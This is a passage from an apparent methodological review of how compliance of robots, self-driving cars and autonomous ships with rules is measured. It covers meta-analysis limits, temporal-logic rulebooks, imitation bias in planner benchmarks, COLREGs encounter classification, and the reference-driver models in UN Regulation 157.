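These counts describe what researchers work on. None of the three reviews gives an average failure rate for robots or a typical margin of safety. Araujo and colleagues found a reason for this, which is that many papers had no rigorous measure of how well their technique worked. Most of the others used generic measures, such as the number of failures found, the number of states in the model or the time that verification took. A count of ten failures could come from a hundred easy runs or a thousand hard ones, and verification time depends partly on the computer. Araujo and colleagues also noted that various types of autonomous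 system lack consolidated benchmarks.

Chur and colleagues reached much the same view four years later. They found that robotics lacks standard test procedures and test courses, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Their scheme includes compliance testing, but they describe only a few examples. One is a method by Sohail and colleagues, who turned requirements from robot standards into simulation scenarios that other teams can reuse. Results from such scenarios would be easier to combine because teams could run different robots through the same test.

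Even simple counts depend on how the reviewers searched. Azaiez and colleagues named model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification (checking a system while it runs) in their search terms, and warn that this may be why the three rank highest in their table. They also report that 17% of papers combined several formal methods, up from 13% in a 2019 survey. But they used broader search terms and more sources than the earlier survey, and they concede that comparing the two is not straightforward. The change in method could easily explain the rise.

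Screening adds more variation. When pairs of authors on Chur and colleagues' team judged papers independently, they agreed on half of 60 titles and 71% of 160 abstracts. They discussed their disagreements before going on. Pita Lorenzo wrote her review alone and describes no second reader. Her criterion, "extrapolable", is so loose that another reviewer might well have chosen a different 22 studies.

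### What pooling needs

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. This makes sense only if the studies are alike in certain respects:

- They measure the same outcome. The smallest and the average distance to pedestrians are both in metres, but the mean of 0.47 m from one study and 0.90 m from another describes nothing.
- They use the same denominator. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 runs, passes five people on each, and crowds one person on each of four runs. It broke the rule on 20% of its runs, or in 4% of its encounters.
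- They report their uncertainty, or enough data to work it out. Four bad runs in 20 and 40 in 200 are both 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42% in the smaller study and from 15% to 26% in the larger.

The uncertainty matters because it determines how much each study counts. In the usual method, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the individual results *θ*ᵢ:

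$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the standard error of study *i*, and *τ*² is the variance of the real differences between studies, which reviewers set to zero if they assume all studies estimate the same quantity. A study that reports only "compliant" has no *s*ᵢ, so reviewers cannot weight it.

Dental surgery has studies that meet these conditions fairly well. *Robotic Computer‐Assisted Dental Implant Surgery Versus Free‐Hand and Guided Techniques* (Ainoosah, Al‐Gabri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials with 529 implants. All seven reported how far each implant ended up from its planned position, in millimetres at the neck and tip and in degrees of tilt. In the five trials that compared robots with surgeons working freehand, covering 444 implants, the robots' pooled error was smaller by 0.64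 mm at the neck (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.71), by 1.10 mm at the tip and by 4.56° in tilt. Nobody could calculate a comparable pooled result for robots' compliance with the AI Act.

The trials still differed in their measurement methods. In five, the researchers took a CT scan immediately after surgery; in one, they took it within a week; and in another, they scanned the mouth optically three months later. Four trials used one program to compare plan and result, two used another, and one did not name its software. Ainoosah and colleagues conclude that the deviation values are "not fully comparable across studies". For tilt, they attribute 87% of the variation between trials to something other than chance. The robots, implants and patients also varied, so differences in measurement probably explain only part of it.

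Operating time was harder to compare, although every trial that reported it used minutes. One team measured from the local anaesthetic, another from when the patient lay down, and a third from the start of drilling, while a fourth did not report its starting point.

A narrow interval can also hide how much the estimate depends on one study. The largest trial, with 200 implants, gets about 80% of the weight in the estimate for the neck, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. It has less than half of the implants, but its results vary little, so its standard error is small. According to Ainoosah and colleagues, it also gives the least detail about its methods of the seven, and it does not identify its robot.

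In these trials, each team measured the robot's work and the surgeon's work in the same way, so most of the laboratory's bias cancels out when the two are compared. A study that reports whether a single robot complied has no comparison group, so all of the assessor's bias stays in the result.

The pooled figure doesn't provide a pass mark either. Ainoosah and colleagues found no validated threshold linking these deviations to patients' long-term outcomes, so it is not known whether a deviation of 0.64 mm affects those outcomes.

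### Reviewing without a pooled number

When studies are too different to pool, reviewers can write a structured narrative synthesis. They group the studies by a feature chosen in advance, report each result with its own definition and unit, and describe in words what each group's results support. Ainoosah and colleagues planned for this and did it for operating time, listing the definitions and reporting each comparison. In two trials, robots took about 21 minutes, compared with 14 for surgeons who drilled with their position tracked on a screen. The two teams timed different intervals, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers declined to conclude from all the trials whether robots are slower.

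Pita Lorenzo's review contains something similar, and it is more useful than the percentages. For each duty, she asks what existing tools can do. On human oversight, she finds emergency switches and signals that show an operator whether the robot is still running, but no suitable real-time interface for intervening in its planning. On traceability, she finds tools that log events and track model versions, but no ROS library that automatically links sensor data, AI decisions and security logs. A developer could check each of these findings, and none depends on whether the search returned 243 records or 365.

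A reviewer's preferences can affect the result of a narrative synthesis more easily than the result of a formula. Reviewers who finish by counting the favourable studies give a trial of 20 implants the same weight as one of 200. A table of each study's system, criterion, measure, pass mark and test conditions would help readers see which studies are similar enough to compare.

Reviewers can also reanalyze the raw data. If research teams published logs of where the robot and the people around it were at each moment, a reviewer could apply one criterion and one measure to all of them, which would make studies that had reported different distances comparable. Few reviewers can do this. In Conti and colleagues' sample, only 13 of the 35 papers made even their code available. The reviewer would also have to turn the legal duty into a formula that a computer can apply to the logs, and two reviewers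 might write different formulas.

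## Experiments that change how a rule is written as a formula

Researchers can test how much the choice of formula matters by rewriting the formula, applying it to the same recorded driving and counting what changes. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) did this with traffic rules. The average agreement between the formulas and human judges barely changed, but dozens of individual results changed, as did hundreds of the reasons behind them.

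### From a sentence to a score

Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules from earlier work, ranging from not hitting pedestrians to not jolting passengers. They wrote 14 of them in signal temporal logic, a logic for quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed. The duty to stay on the correct side of the road translates roughly as follows.

1. Decide what the computer observes. At each moment *t*, the simulator supplies the car's outline from above, *p*(*t*), and the map supplies *W*(*t*), the area that belongs only to the wrong side of the road.
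2. Write the condition for one moment: the outline and the wrong side do not overlap.
3. Add time. The operator **G** ("globally") requires the condition at every moment of the run. Another operator, **F** ("eventually"), requires it at some moment, which suits a rule such as reaching the destination.
4. Add a violation score, which is positive if the car breaks the rule and grows with the size of the breach. For this rule it is the area of overlap, summed over all time steps.

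In symbols, the rule and its score are

$$\mathbf{G}_{[T_1,T_2]}\big(p(t)\cap W(t)=\varnothing\big), \qquad \text{score}=\sum_t \operatorname{area}\big(p(t)\cap W(t)\big)$$

The formula on the left is the criterion, the score is the measure, and the pass mark is zero.

Writing a traffic rule as a formula requires choices that the law doesn't specify. Chang and colleagues score speeding by the square of the largest excess, so driving 3 m/s over the limit counts nine times as much as driving 1 m/s over. To score leaving the road, they started with how much of the car's area was off the road. But that area stops growing once the whole car is off, so they added the squared distance from the road.

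Formulas are also easy to get wrong. The paper's table gives the rule on time to collision with other vehicles a violation score in units of acceleration, apparently copied from the rule above it. The team's code may well be correct, but anyone who worked from the printed formula would measure a different quantity.

### Which rule gives way

A car sometimes has to break one rule to obey another. In one of the paper's examples, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which avoided the rider by swerving almost into the oncoming lane. A rulebook handles such conflicts by combining a set of rules with a statement of which take priority over which. It does not have to rank every pair, so it can include rules for clearance on the left and on the right without giving either priority.

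Chang and colleagues sum up a drive in one number, the error value. Each broken rule *r* weighs 2 to the power of *m*ᵣ, the number of rules that rank below it:

$$E=\sum_{r\ \text{broken}} 2^{m_r}$$

Their example has four rules. "No collision" ranks highest, another rule ranks second, and two rules, one of which is clearance on the right, tie for last. The weights are 2³, 2², 2⁰ and 2⁰, or 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that collides with something and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. The powers of two ensure that breaking one rule always adds more to the score than breaking every rule below it. Here, a collision adds 8, while breaking the other three rules adds 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

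The error value does not reflect how badly the car broke each rule, so a scrape and a crash at full speed both add 8. It also depends on the length of the rulebook. If somebody adds a fifth rule below the other four, the weights become 16, 8, 2, 2 and 1, and the same drive gets 18 instead of 9. Chang and colleagues divide by the highest possible total when they report results. This narrows the gap, but the drive would still get 0.64 with four rules and 0.62 with five. Two teams with different rulebooks therefore cannot compare their error values directly, even for the same drive.

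The team also chose how to rank the rules. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ different orders, so the team sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road. The team describes this order as a baseline that users can change, for instance for an ambulance that has to drive against traffic.

### Three rewrites of the same rules

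Chang and colleagues checked their formulas against an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios. Each scenario has several possible paths for the car, and human judges had said which of two paths they preferred. The team applied the rulebook to each pair and counted how often its ranking matched the human consensus. They tested only 15 of the 19 rules, leaving out those on progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset.

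They then rewrote one formula at a time.

| Formula | Agreement with human judges | Preferences that changed | Deciding rules that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up all the shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: define "ahead", "left" and "right" by where the car points instead of where it will go | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side: test the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

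The last rewrite changed 69 preferences, but agreement fell by only two percentage points. This is possible because agreement records only the net effect of the changes. If *N* is the number of comparisons, *g* the number that newly match the human judges and *l* the number that no longer do, then

$$\Delta A = \frac{g-l}{N}$$

Suppose that, out of 2,000 comparisons, rewriting the formula corrected 14 and made 55 wrong. Agreement would fall by about two percentage points. If it had corrected 34 and made 35 wrong, the same number of preferences would have changed, but agreement would have fallen by only 0.05 points. In that second case, a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the two formulas were interchangeable.

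Changes in the deciding rule matter even more for compliance. When the team redefined "ahead", "left" and "right", the rule that decided the comparison changed 251 times, while the preferred path changed only 23 times. So in at least 228 comparisons, the same path won for a different reason. Someone who only wants the better path can ignore this, but an assessor has to name the duty the car breached, and an engineer has to know which behaviour to fix.

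The agreement figure is also weak evidence of which formula is right. Individual judges agreed with the consensus only about 84% of the time, so 79% and 81% are both fairly close to a person's rate. The judges were also asked for their preferences, not for what was legal. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook favoured a swerve to restore the clearance, but most judges wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that future formulas could separate breaches caused by the car from those caused by others. The same difficulty arises when the child runs up to the delivery robot to pat it.

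The team raised agreement to about 86% by choosing a different order of rule groups for each scenario. They appear to have tuned and scored each order on the same comparisons, so some of that gain is probably overfitting. A regulator would also have trouble with a rulebook whose priorities changed between scenarios, unless the triggers for each change were fixed in advance.

### A car 0.3 metres over the centre line

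Suppose a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long drives parallel to the centre line with 0.3 m of its width on the wrong side. Under the original formula, the car breaks the "correct side" rule. The overlap is 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 m², and if this lasts for two seconds at ten time steps per second, the score is 20 × 1.35 = 27. Under the rewritten formula, the car complies fully because its centre is still 0.6 m inside its own lane.

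The centre-point formula allows a driver to edge 0.3 m over the line to get past a parked van, which few people would object to, but it also allows a car to be 0.8 m over. In 3 m lanes, an oncoming car of the same width in the middle of its lane is only 0.6 m from the line, so the two cars would collide. If the rule exists to keep the other lane free for oncoming traffic, testing the car's outline is more valid. An assessor who found the outline test too strict could add a small permitted overlap to it, which would at least put the tolerance in writing.

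The score adds complications of its own:

- A lorry 12 m long that strays by the same 0.3 m gets 3.6 m² per time step, against 1.35 m² for the car.
- A laboratory that samples 20 times per second would report 54 for the car instead of 27, unless it multiplies each area by the length of the time step.
- A car that is 0.9 m over the line for half a second gets 20.25. This is less than 27, although its worst moment was three times as bad. A formula that took the largest overlap would put the two cars in the opposite order.

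The third complication resembles the choice between the smallest and the average distance for the delivery robot. The corresponding change to the clearance rules altered only six preferences in the human-judged dataset, so this choice may seldom matter in ordinary traffic. It would matter more in a test built around brief, severe intrusions.

### A score that rewards imitation

Some rules in automated evaluations have no basis in traffic law. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner called W-SQP on 150 recorded driving scenes from a public Waymo dataset. For each scene, a simulator replayed the human driver's run as a reference, then let the planner drive the same scene. An evaluator with 25 rules scored both runs by the share of time steps without a violation.

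| Group of rules | Number of rules | Planner minus human replay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and traffic regulation | 16 | −0.04 |
| Comfort and control | 7 | −0.75 |
| Closeness to the recorded path | 2 | −10.1 |

One of the two rules in the last row counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 m from where the human was at that moment. The other allows 4 m but also limits the difference in direction. The replay gets 100% on both because it is the recorded path. On an empty road with two 3 m lanes, a planner that drove exactly like the human but in the other lane would break the 2.4 m rule at every moment without doing anything unsafe or illegal.

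An equal-weight average over all 25 rules gives

$$\frac{16\times(-0.04)+7\times(-0.75)+2\times(-10.1)}{25}\approx -1.04$$

and the two imitation rules supply more than three quarters of this gap. Hajieghrary and colleagues also counted wins and losses, treating differences of up to half a point as a draw. On the combined score, the planner lost to the human in 44 scenes and won in 32. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules alone, it lost in 30 and won in 34.

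A combined score can also rank planners in the wrong order. The study included two simpler planners. The first steers towards a point further along the route and keeps its distance from the car in front, and the second simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best. Compared with the human, the first was 1.9 points worse on safety and regulation and 2.5 points better on comfort and control. The second was worse on both, by 2.2 and 1.9 points respectively. The first planner therefore did better in both areas, but it lost 67.0 points on imitation, against 32.1 for the second. So an average over all 25 rules ranks the first planner lower, at about −5.9 against −4.5, even though it drove better.

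Even when the rules are separated, averaging their results can hide differences between them. The −0.04 is an average over 16 rules, some of which the planner broke noticeably more often than the human did. Its compliance was 2.9 points lower on staying off surfaces that cars cannot cross, 2.3 points lower on the speed limit and 2.1 points lower on staying on the drivable surface. It made up for this mainly by keeping a better distance from the vehicles around it. A regulator would be unlikely to accept a larger gap to the car in front as compensation for driving off the road. The planner's advantage on distance may also be overstated, because a replayed human cannot react when the simulated traffic behaves differently.

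The percentages also depend on the denominator, because the evaluator divides violations by all the time steps in a scene, including those in which the rule does not apply. If the stop-sign rule applies for 10 of 200 steps and the car drives straight through, it still scores 95% on that rule. The evaluator never records a violation of its turn-signal rule, so every planner scores 100% on it. The human replay scored only 55% on sideways clearance, so either the human drove badly for much of the time or the limit is too strict. Hajieghrary and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as absolute measures of compliance. Comparing two drivers in the same scene is safer, because the rules apply at nearly the same moments for both.

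The planner and the evaluator use different formulas for keeping clear of other vehicles. The planner tries to keep the centres of two vehicles at least 3 m apart, while the evaluator measures from corner to corner and requires about 0.6 m. Two cars, each 4.5 m long, standing nose to tail with their centres 4.6 m apart satisfy the planner's formula by 1.6 m but fail the evaluator's, because the gap between them is only 10 cm.

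All but one of the team work for a company that develops self-driving trucks. The team built the planner and the evaluator and divided the rules into groups, so it had an interest in a division that favoured its planner. The case for leaving out the imitation rules is still convincing, because it follows from how those rules are defined. The claim that the planner matches the human on safety is weaker, because on 50 scenes chosen at random rather than for their complexity, the average gap on the safety and regulatory rules was −1.0 points.

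A benchmark can fix this with little effort by reporting imitation separately, as two widely used benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, already do according to Hajieghrary and colleagues. It can also rewrite the rule. For example, "keeps to its route" is an imitation rule if the formula compares the car with the recorded path, but an ordinary driving rule if the formula uses the roads on the map. A reader who sees only the rule's name cannot tell which formula the benchmark used.

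### Collision rules without distances

Comparison is easier for ships in one respect, because the same traffic rules, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), apply everywhere on the high seas. They require ships to pass at "a safe distance" and to take "early and substantial action", but give no number for either. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, remark that the 41 rules contain no measurable quantities for judging compliance, and that seafarers themselves disagree on what distance is safe. This gap matters more now that an international code, adopted in 2026, requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs.

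Often the first step is to decide which rule applies. When two ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course. The regulations do not specify the angle at which a head-on meeting becomes a crossing. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) report in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* that earlier studies used limits of 15° or 5° to either side, and they chose 5°. For example, a ship might approach a vessel from 10° to port (left), on a heading 10° away from exactly opposite, so that it crosses from left to right. Under a 15° limit this is a head-on meeting and the vessel breaks the rule if it holds its course, but under a 5° limit it is a crossing and the vessel must hold its course.

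Sharp limits can also leave some encounters unclassified. Waltz and Okhrin treat a meeting as head-on if the other ship is within 5° of dead ahead and its heading is within 5° of exactly opposite. A ship that lies 6° to starboard on an exactly opposite heading fits none of their four categories. If it starts 3 km away and neither ship turns, the two will pass about 314 m apart. Waltz and Okhrin simulate a tanker 320 m long, surrounded by a safety zone that extends one to three ship lengths, depending on the direction. They count another ship's entry into this zone as a collision, so this encounter would end in a "collision" without triggering any of the steering rules. Their separate measure of collision risk would still reflect the danger. The COLREGs handle such cases by telling a ship that is in any doubt to assume that the meeting is head-on, but a formula with a fixed limit makes no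 allowance for doubt.

### What 100% success means

Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated ship by trial and error. They could not write the COLREGs into the training directly, so they used an index of collision risk as a stand-in. The index combines the other ship's present distance, direction and speed of approach with how close it is predicted to come and how soon. The team took its starting weights from earlier work and adjusted them until the simulated ship behaved as they wanted. In tests against one other ship at a time, the success rate was 100% in head-on meetings, crossings from starboard and crossings from port.

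This is a good result, but the tests were narrow. The other ship's starting angle and course varied by only 5° to either side. Even if the team ran 100 episodes of each type, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Larsen and colleagues also give no formula that separates success from failure, and write only that the ship showed the correct behaviour. This leaves a gap for crossings from port, because they limited the study to Rules 14 to 16, which in that situation place the duty to give way on the other ship. A successful episode could therefore mean that the ship held its course or that it moved out of the way. They acknowledge that nobody can accurately claim full compliance for an autonomous ship until the regulations exist in machine-readable form.

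*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a form. It uses temporal-logic formulas for three duties: giving way, holding course when the other ship has to give way, and not colliding. Each formula yields a score for every pair of ships. The collision score is the highest relative speed while the ships are closer than a set radius, so a low-speed collision counts for less than a high-speed one.

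They rank the duties only as far as the law does. Avoiding collisions comes before the other rules, because the COLREGs allow a ship to depart from those rules to escape immediate danger. Where the law gives no ranking, two plans can be incomparable. One plan is at least as good as another only if, for every score on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. In their simplest example, two robots meet in a corridor. One plan keeps enough distance but leaves the permitted area, and another stays inside the area but passes too close. If the regulator has not ranked those two rules, neither plan is better. The error value would still give each plan a number. If both rules were at the bottom of the rulebook, the plans would tie, wrongly suggesting that someone had judged the two breaches equally bad.

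Lercher and colleagues tested seven encounters with two to four ships. With more than two ships, full compliance can be impossible, because the COLREGs cover ships only in pairs. For example, a ship that is being overtaken by one ship while another crosses from starboard must hold its course for the first and turn for the second, so it will break a rule either way. The team therefore checked whether each violation had been avoidable. They found that every violation either followed from a conflict with a duty of higher or unranked priority or was unavoidable with the manoeuvres available to the ship in the model. With fewer manoeuvres in the model, more violations would count as unavoidable.

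| Study | How it judges compliance | Encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | Correct behaviour under Rules 14–16, without a stated formula | Three types, always two ships | 100% success in each type |
| Patil and colleagues | The planner selects manoeuvres on the side that the rules require | One with two ships, one with three | Compliant in both, with closest distances of 552 m and 597 m |
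| Lercher and colleagues | Temporal-logic scores for three duties, partly ranked | Seven, with two to four ships | Violations, all of them forced or unavoidable |

The results in this table do not justify ranking Larsen and colleagues first and Lercher and colleagues last, even though only the latter report violations. A ship that never meets two others at once never faces conflicting duties, and a study without a formula for holding course cannot detect a failure to hold it. The results are also in different units (a share of episodes, a distance in metres and a list of excused breaches), with no conversion between them.

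Even distances are hard to interpret without a shared formula. In the risk index that Larsen and colleagues used, the factor for the closest distance is 1, the riskiest value, up to 320 m and falls to 0 at 1,500 m. A pass at 552 m, the closest that Patil and colleagues recorded, would get about 0.65. Around the tanker that Waltz and Okhrin simulated, the same pass would count as a collision in some directions and as safe in others. Lercher and colleagues would give it a perfect score for avoiding collisions, provided that their collision radius was smaller than 552 m. Researchers in this field do share some scenarios, since Patil and colleagues and Waltz and Okhrin both took test encounters from a collection known as the Imazu problems. To rank the ships, they would also have to publish the tracks and run one set of formulas over all of them.

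## Simulations that change the reference driver, the scenarios or the pass mark

Some duties concern the outcome of a drive more than its manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide whether a collision was preventable, an assessor can simulate the same situation with a reference driver (a model of a competent human) and see whether that driver also crashes. Researchers have changed the reference driver, simplified the traffic scenarios and moved the pass mark, and any of these changes can alter the verdict on a vehicle even when its behaviour stays the same.

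### Two drivers in one regulation

The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, but amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Unlike the broader UN rules of 2026, it describes specific reference drivers. An annex in the text published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, covers three critical situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Assessors can use either of two "performance models" as guidance on which collisions were preventable.

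Model 1 reacts to emergencies. In a cut-in, it works as follows.

1. The driver notices the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s pass before braking starts.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s.

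Model 2, known as the fuzzy safety model, also brakes gently as a precaution. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score *P* rises when the gap is too small for comfortable braking if the other car brakes hard, and the critical score *C* rises when a collision is close. The deceleration in m/s² is

$$b=\begin{cases}4P & \text{if } C=0\\ 4+2C & \text{if } C>0\end{cases}$$

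The driver therefore brakes at 2 m/s² when the proactive score is 0.5, and at 5 m/s² when the critical score is 0.5. The driver's reaction time is 0.75 s.

The annex does not rank the two models. It says that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and the main text requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can. A strict assessor could therefore fail a vehicle for a crash that neither model would have avoided.

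### A cut-in at 15 metres

Suppose an automated car is closing at 10 m/s on a slower car in the next lane. The slower car starts to change lanes, moving sideways at 1 m/s, and is 15 m ahead when it leaves the wandering zone. A driver who reacts after *t* seconds and then brakes at *b* needs a distance of

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to get rid of the closing speed *v*. With model 1's delay of 1.15 s and braking at 7.6 m/s², this is 11.5 + 6.6, or about 18 m, so the driver crashes. A driver who reacts after 0.5 s needs about 12 m and does not. If the automated car crashes here, model 1 would excuse it, while the faster driver would count the crash against it.

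The formula assumes the brakes reach full force at once. With the regulation's 0.6 s build-up, the distances grow to about 21 m and 14.5 m. The verdicts stay the same, but the faster driver has only half a metre to spare.

Model 2 brakes less hard than model 1 but can react before the other car leaves the wandering zone. In this example, it can start reacting when the car first moves sideways, at a gap of almost 19 m. If it then brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s², it needs about 18 m and just avoids the crash. The regulation's two models can therefore give different results on whether the same crash was preventable.

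It also matters when the assessor measures the gap. A separate clause of the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a cutting-in vehicle if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

which is 1.18 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s. But the clause applies this test when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. With cars 1.8 m wide and lanes of 3.5 m, that happens about 0.8 s after the car leaves the wandering zone. The gap is then only about 7 m and the time to collision 0.7 s, so the clause does not require the system to avoid the crash. If the gap were still 15 m at that point, the time to collision would be 1.5 s and the system would have to avoid it. Model 1 would avoid it as well, because it would have noticed the car at a gap of almost 23 m. A test report that gives only "a cut-in at 15 m" is therefore incomplete.

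### How the models compare with real drivers

Model 2 was added to the regulation after *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compared four models. Model 1 and a simulated driver built from the clause on time to collision came from the regulation as it then stood. The third was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, under which a car brakes once its distances ahead and to the side are both shorter than the safe minimum. The fourth was the fuzzy safety model, which the team had developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

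Mattas and colleagues argued that the other three models leave out defensive driving, since they either do nothing or brake hard. A person who sees a car drifting towards the lane may ease off early and never face an emergency. In the team's simulations, anticipation greatly changed how many scenarios were preventable, and the fuzzy model agreed best with recorded traffic on German motorways. But the team was judging its own model, and the recordings showed ordinary driving, in which people seldom have to do their best to avoid a crash.

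Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both of the regulation's models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The team removed the volunteer's braking and kept the volunteer's car at constant speed until the model began to brake.

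| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the volunteer | 27 | – |
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | – | 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and model 1 failed to prevent 3 of those 24. That is 12.5%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The explanation for the crashes is more convincing than the percentage. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and model 1 always takes 1.15 s to react, however urgent the situation.

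Near-crash data exclude drivers who failed to avoid the other car, but this probably matters little here, since only 3 of the 685 events the team started with were crashes. The team also left out distracted drivers and those who steered instead of braking. On the other hand, two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the data mostly miss drivers who slowed early enough to avoid harsh braking. Olleja and colleagues believe the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to competent and careful ones. If so, a reference driver that brakes later than most drivers in the sample sets too low a standard.

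The evidence against model 2 is harder to judge. It braked more than 2 s before the volunteer in five events, and once for a car that was still two lanes away. This would be annoying in a real car, but Mattas and colleagues designed the model to classify crashes, not to drive. Olleja and colleagues reply that early braking also affects the classification. Suppose a car drifts slightly, stays in its lane for two seconds and then suddenly cuts in. Model 2 may already have slowed down because of the drift and so avoid a crash that a competent person could not. An automated vehicle that crashed would then fail a stricter standard than the law's. The disagreement depends on whether a careful driver brakes for a small drift, and neither team asked people what they expect of a careful driver.

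Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to the models, such as how fast the other car moves sideways. Model 1 would then react sooner to a sudden cut-in, and model 2 would no longer react to every small drift.

Research teams have also described model 1 differently. In the regulation, the distance over which the driver perceives a cut-in is the other car's sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 s. Mattas and colleagues describe a fixed distance of 0.72 m. The two distances are equal if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, but at 1 m/s the fixed distance delays braking by another 0.3 s. Two papers that report results for the regulation's "competent and careful" driver may therefore be based on simulations of different drivers.

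### Four drivers and three pass marks

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran the same four models on a larger set of scenarios from drone footage of German motorways. They used 362 cut-ins, 819 cases in which the vehicle ahead left the lane, and 482 in which it braked. None of the original recordings contained a crash or near-crash, so they made the scenarios harder by simulating each one ten times, with the car starting between 2 s and 0.2 s behind the other vehicle. This gave 3,620, 8,190 and 4,820 runs.

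The team then applied three pass marks. A run failed the first if the vehicles collided and the second if the time to collision fell to 1 s or less. The third used the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a crash divided by the braking available. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash, and a run failed if the number reached 0.8. The failures in the 3,620 cut-in runs were as follows.

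| Simulated driver | Collision | Time to collision | Braking demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the clause on time to collision | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |
| Model 2 | 387 | 205 | 476 |

The driver built from the clause fails 10% of the runs if only collisions count, 62% if time to collision counts and 69% if braking demand counts. It ranks second of four on collisions and last on the other two measures. The clause specifies when a system must avoid a collision, not how a person should drive. A simulated driver that follows it therefore brakes at the last moment, which often prevents the crash but seldom leaves much margin.

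The other three drivers all had more collisions than failures on time to collision. The limit on time to collision might be expected to be stricter than a ban on collisions, because vehicles normally come close before they touch. But in some runs, the other car hit the simulated driver's car from the side without ever being in front of it, so the computer never calculated a time to collision. At least 81 of model 1's runs and at least 182 of model 2's ended in a crash but passed the limit on time to collision. A laboratory that reported only time to collision would have classed those runs as safe driving.

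The choice between the regulation's two models made the largest difference when the vehicle ahead braked. Model 1 collided in 1,303 of the 4,820 runs and model 2 in 15. If an automated vehicle had crashed in every run, at least 1,288 of those crashes would have been unpreventable by model 1's standard and preventable by model 2's. The models would probably disagree less often in an actual approval. The regulation has model 1 following at a distance of 2 s, while most of these runs started closer. De Gelder and Op den Camp also describe model 1 as starting to react when the time to collision falls below 2 s, whereas in the regulation it starts when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s², which can be sooner.

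### Recorded traffic reduced to a few numbers

A recording of a cut-in contains every vehicle's position many times per second. Testers usually reduce it to a few parameters, such as the two cars' speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. They can then generate new cut-ins by changing these values, estimate how common each combination is, and concentrate on the dangerous ones. But the simplified scenario may have a different outcome from the recorded one.

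De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how often this happens by running each driver on both versions. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded scenarios that also occur in the simplified ones. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified scenarios that also occur in the recorded ones. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}}$$

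Say a driver fails 100 recorded scenarios. In the simplified versions, it fails 60 of the same scenarios and 20 others. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The driver appears to have improved from 100 failures to 80, although its driving hasn't changed.

For cut-ins, the team started with a simplification similar to the regulation's, in which the other car keeps a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. Adding the car's average acceleration brought the results closer to those for the recordings. Some earlier research had assumed that the car changes lanes instantly, which in most cases produced many false failures because the simulated driver had less time to react.

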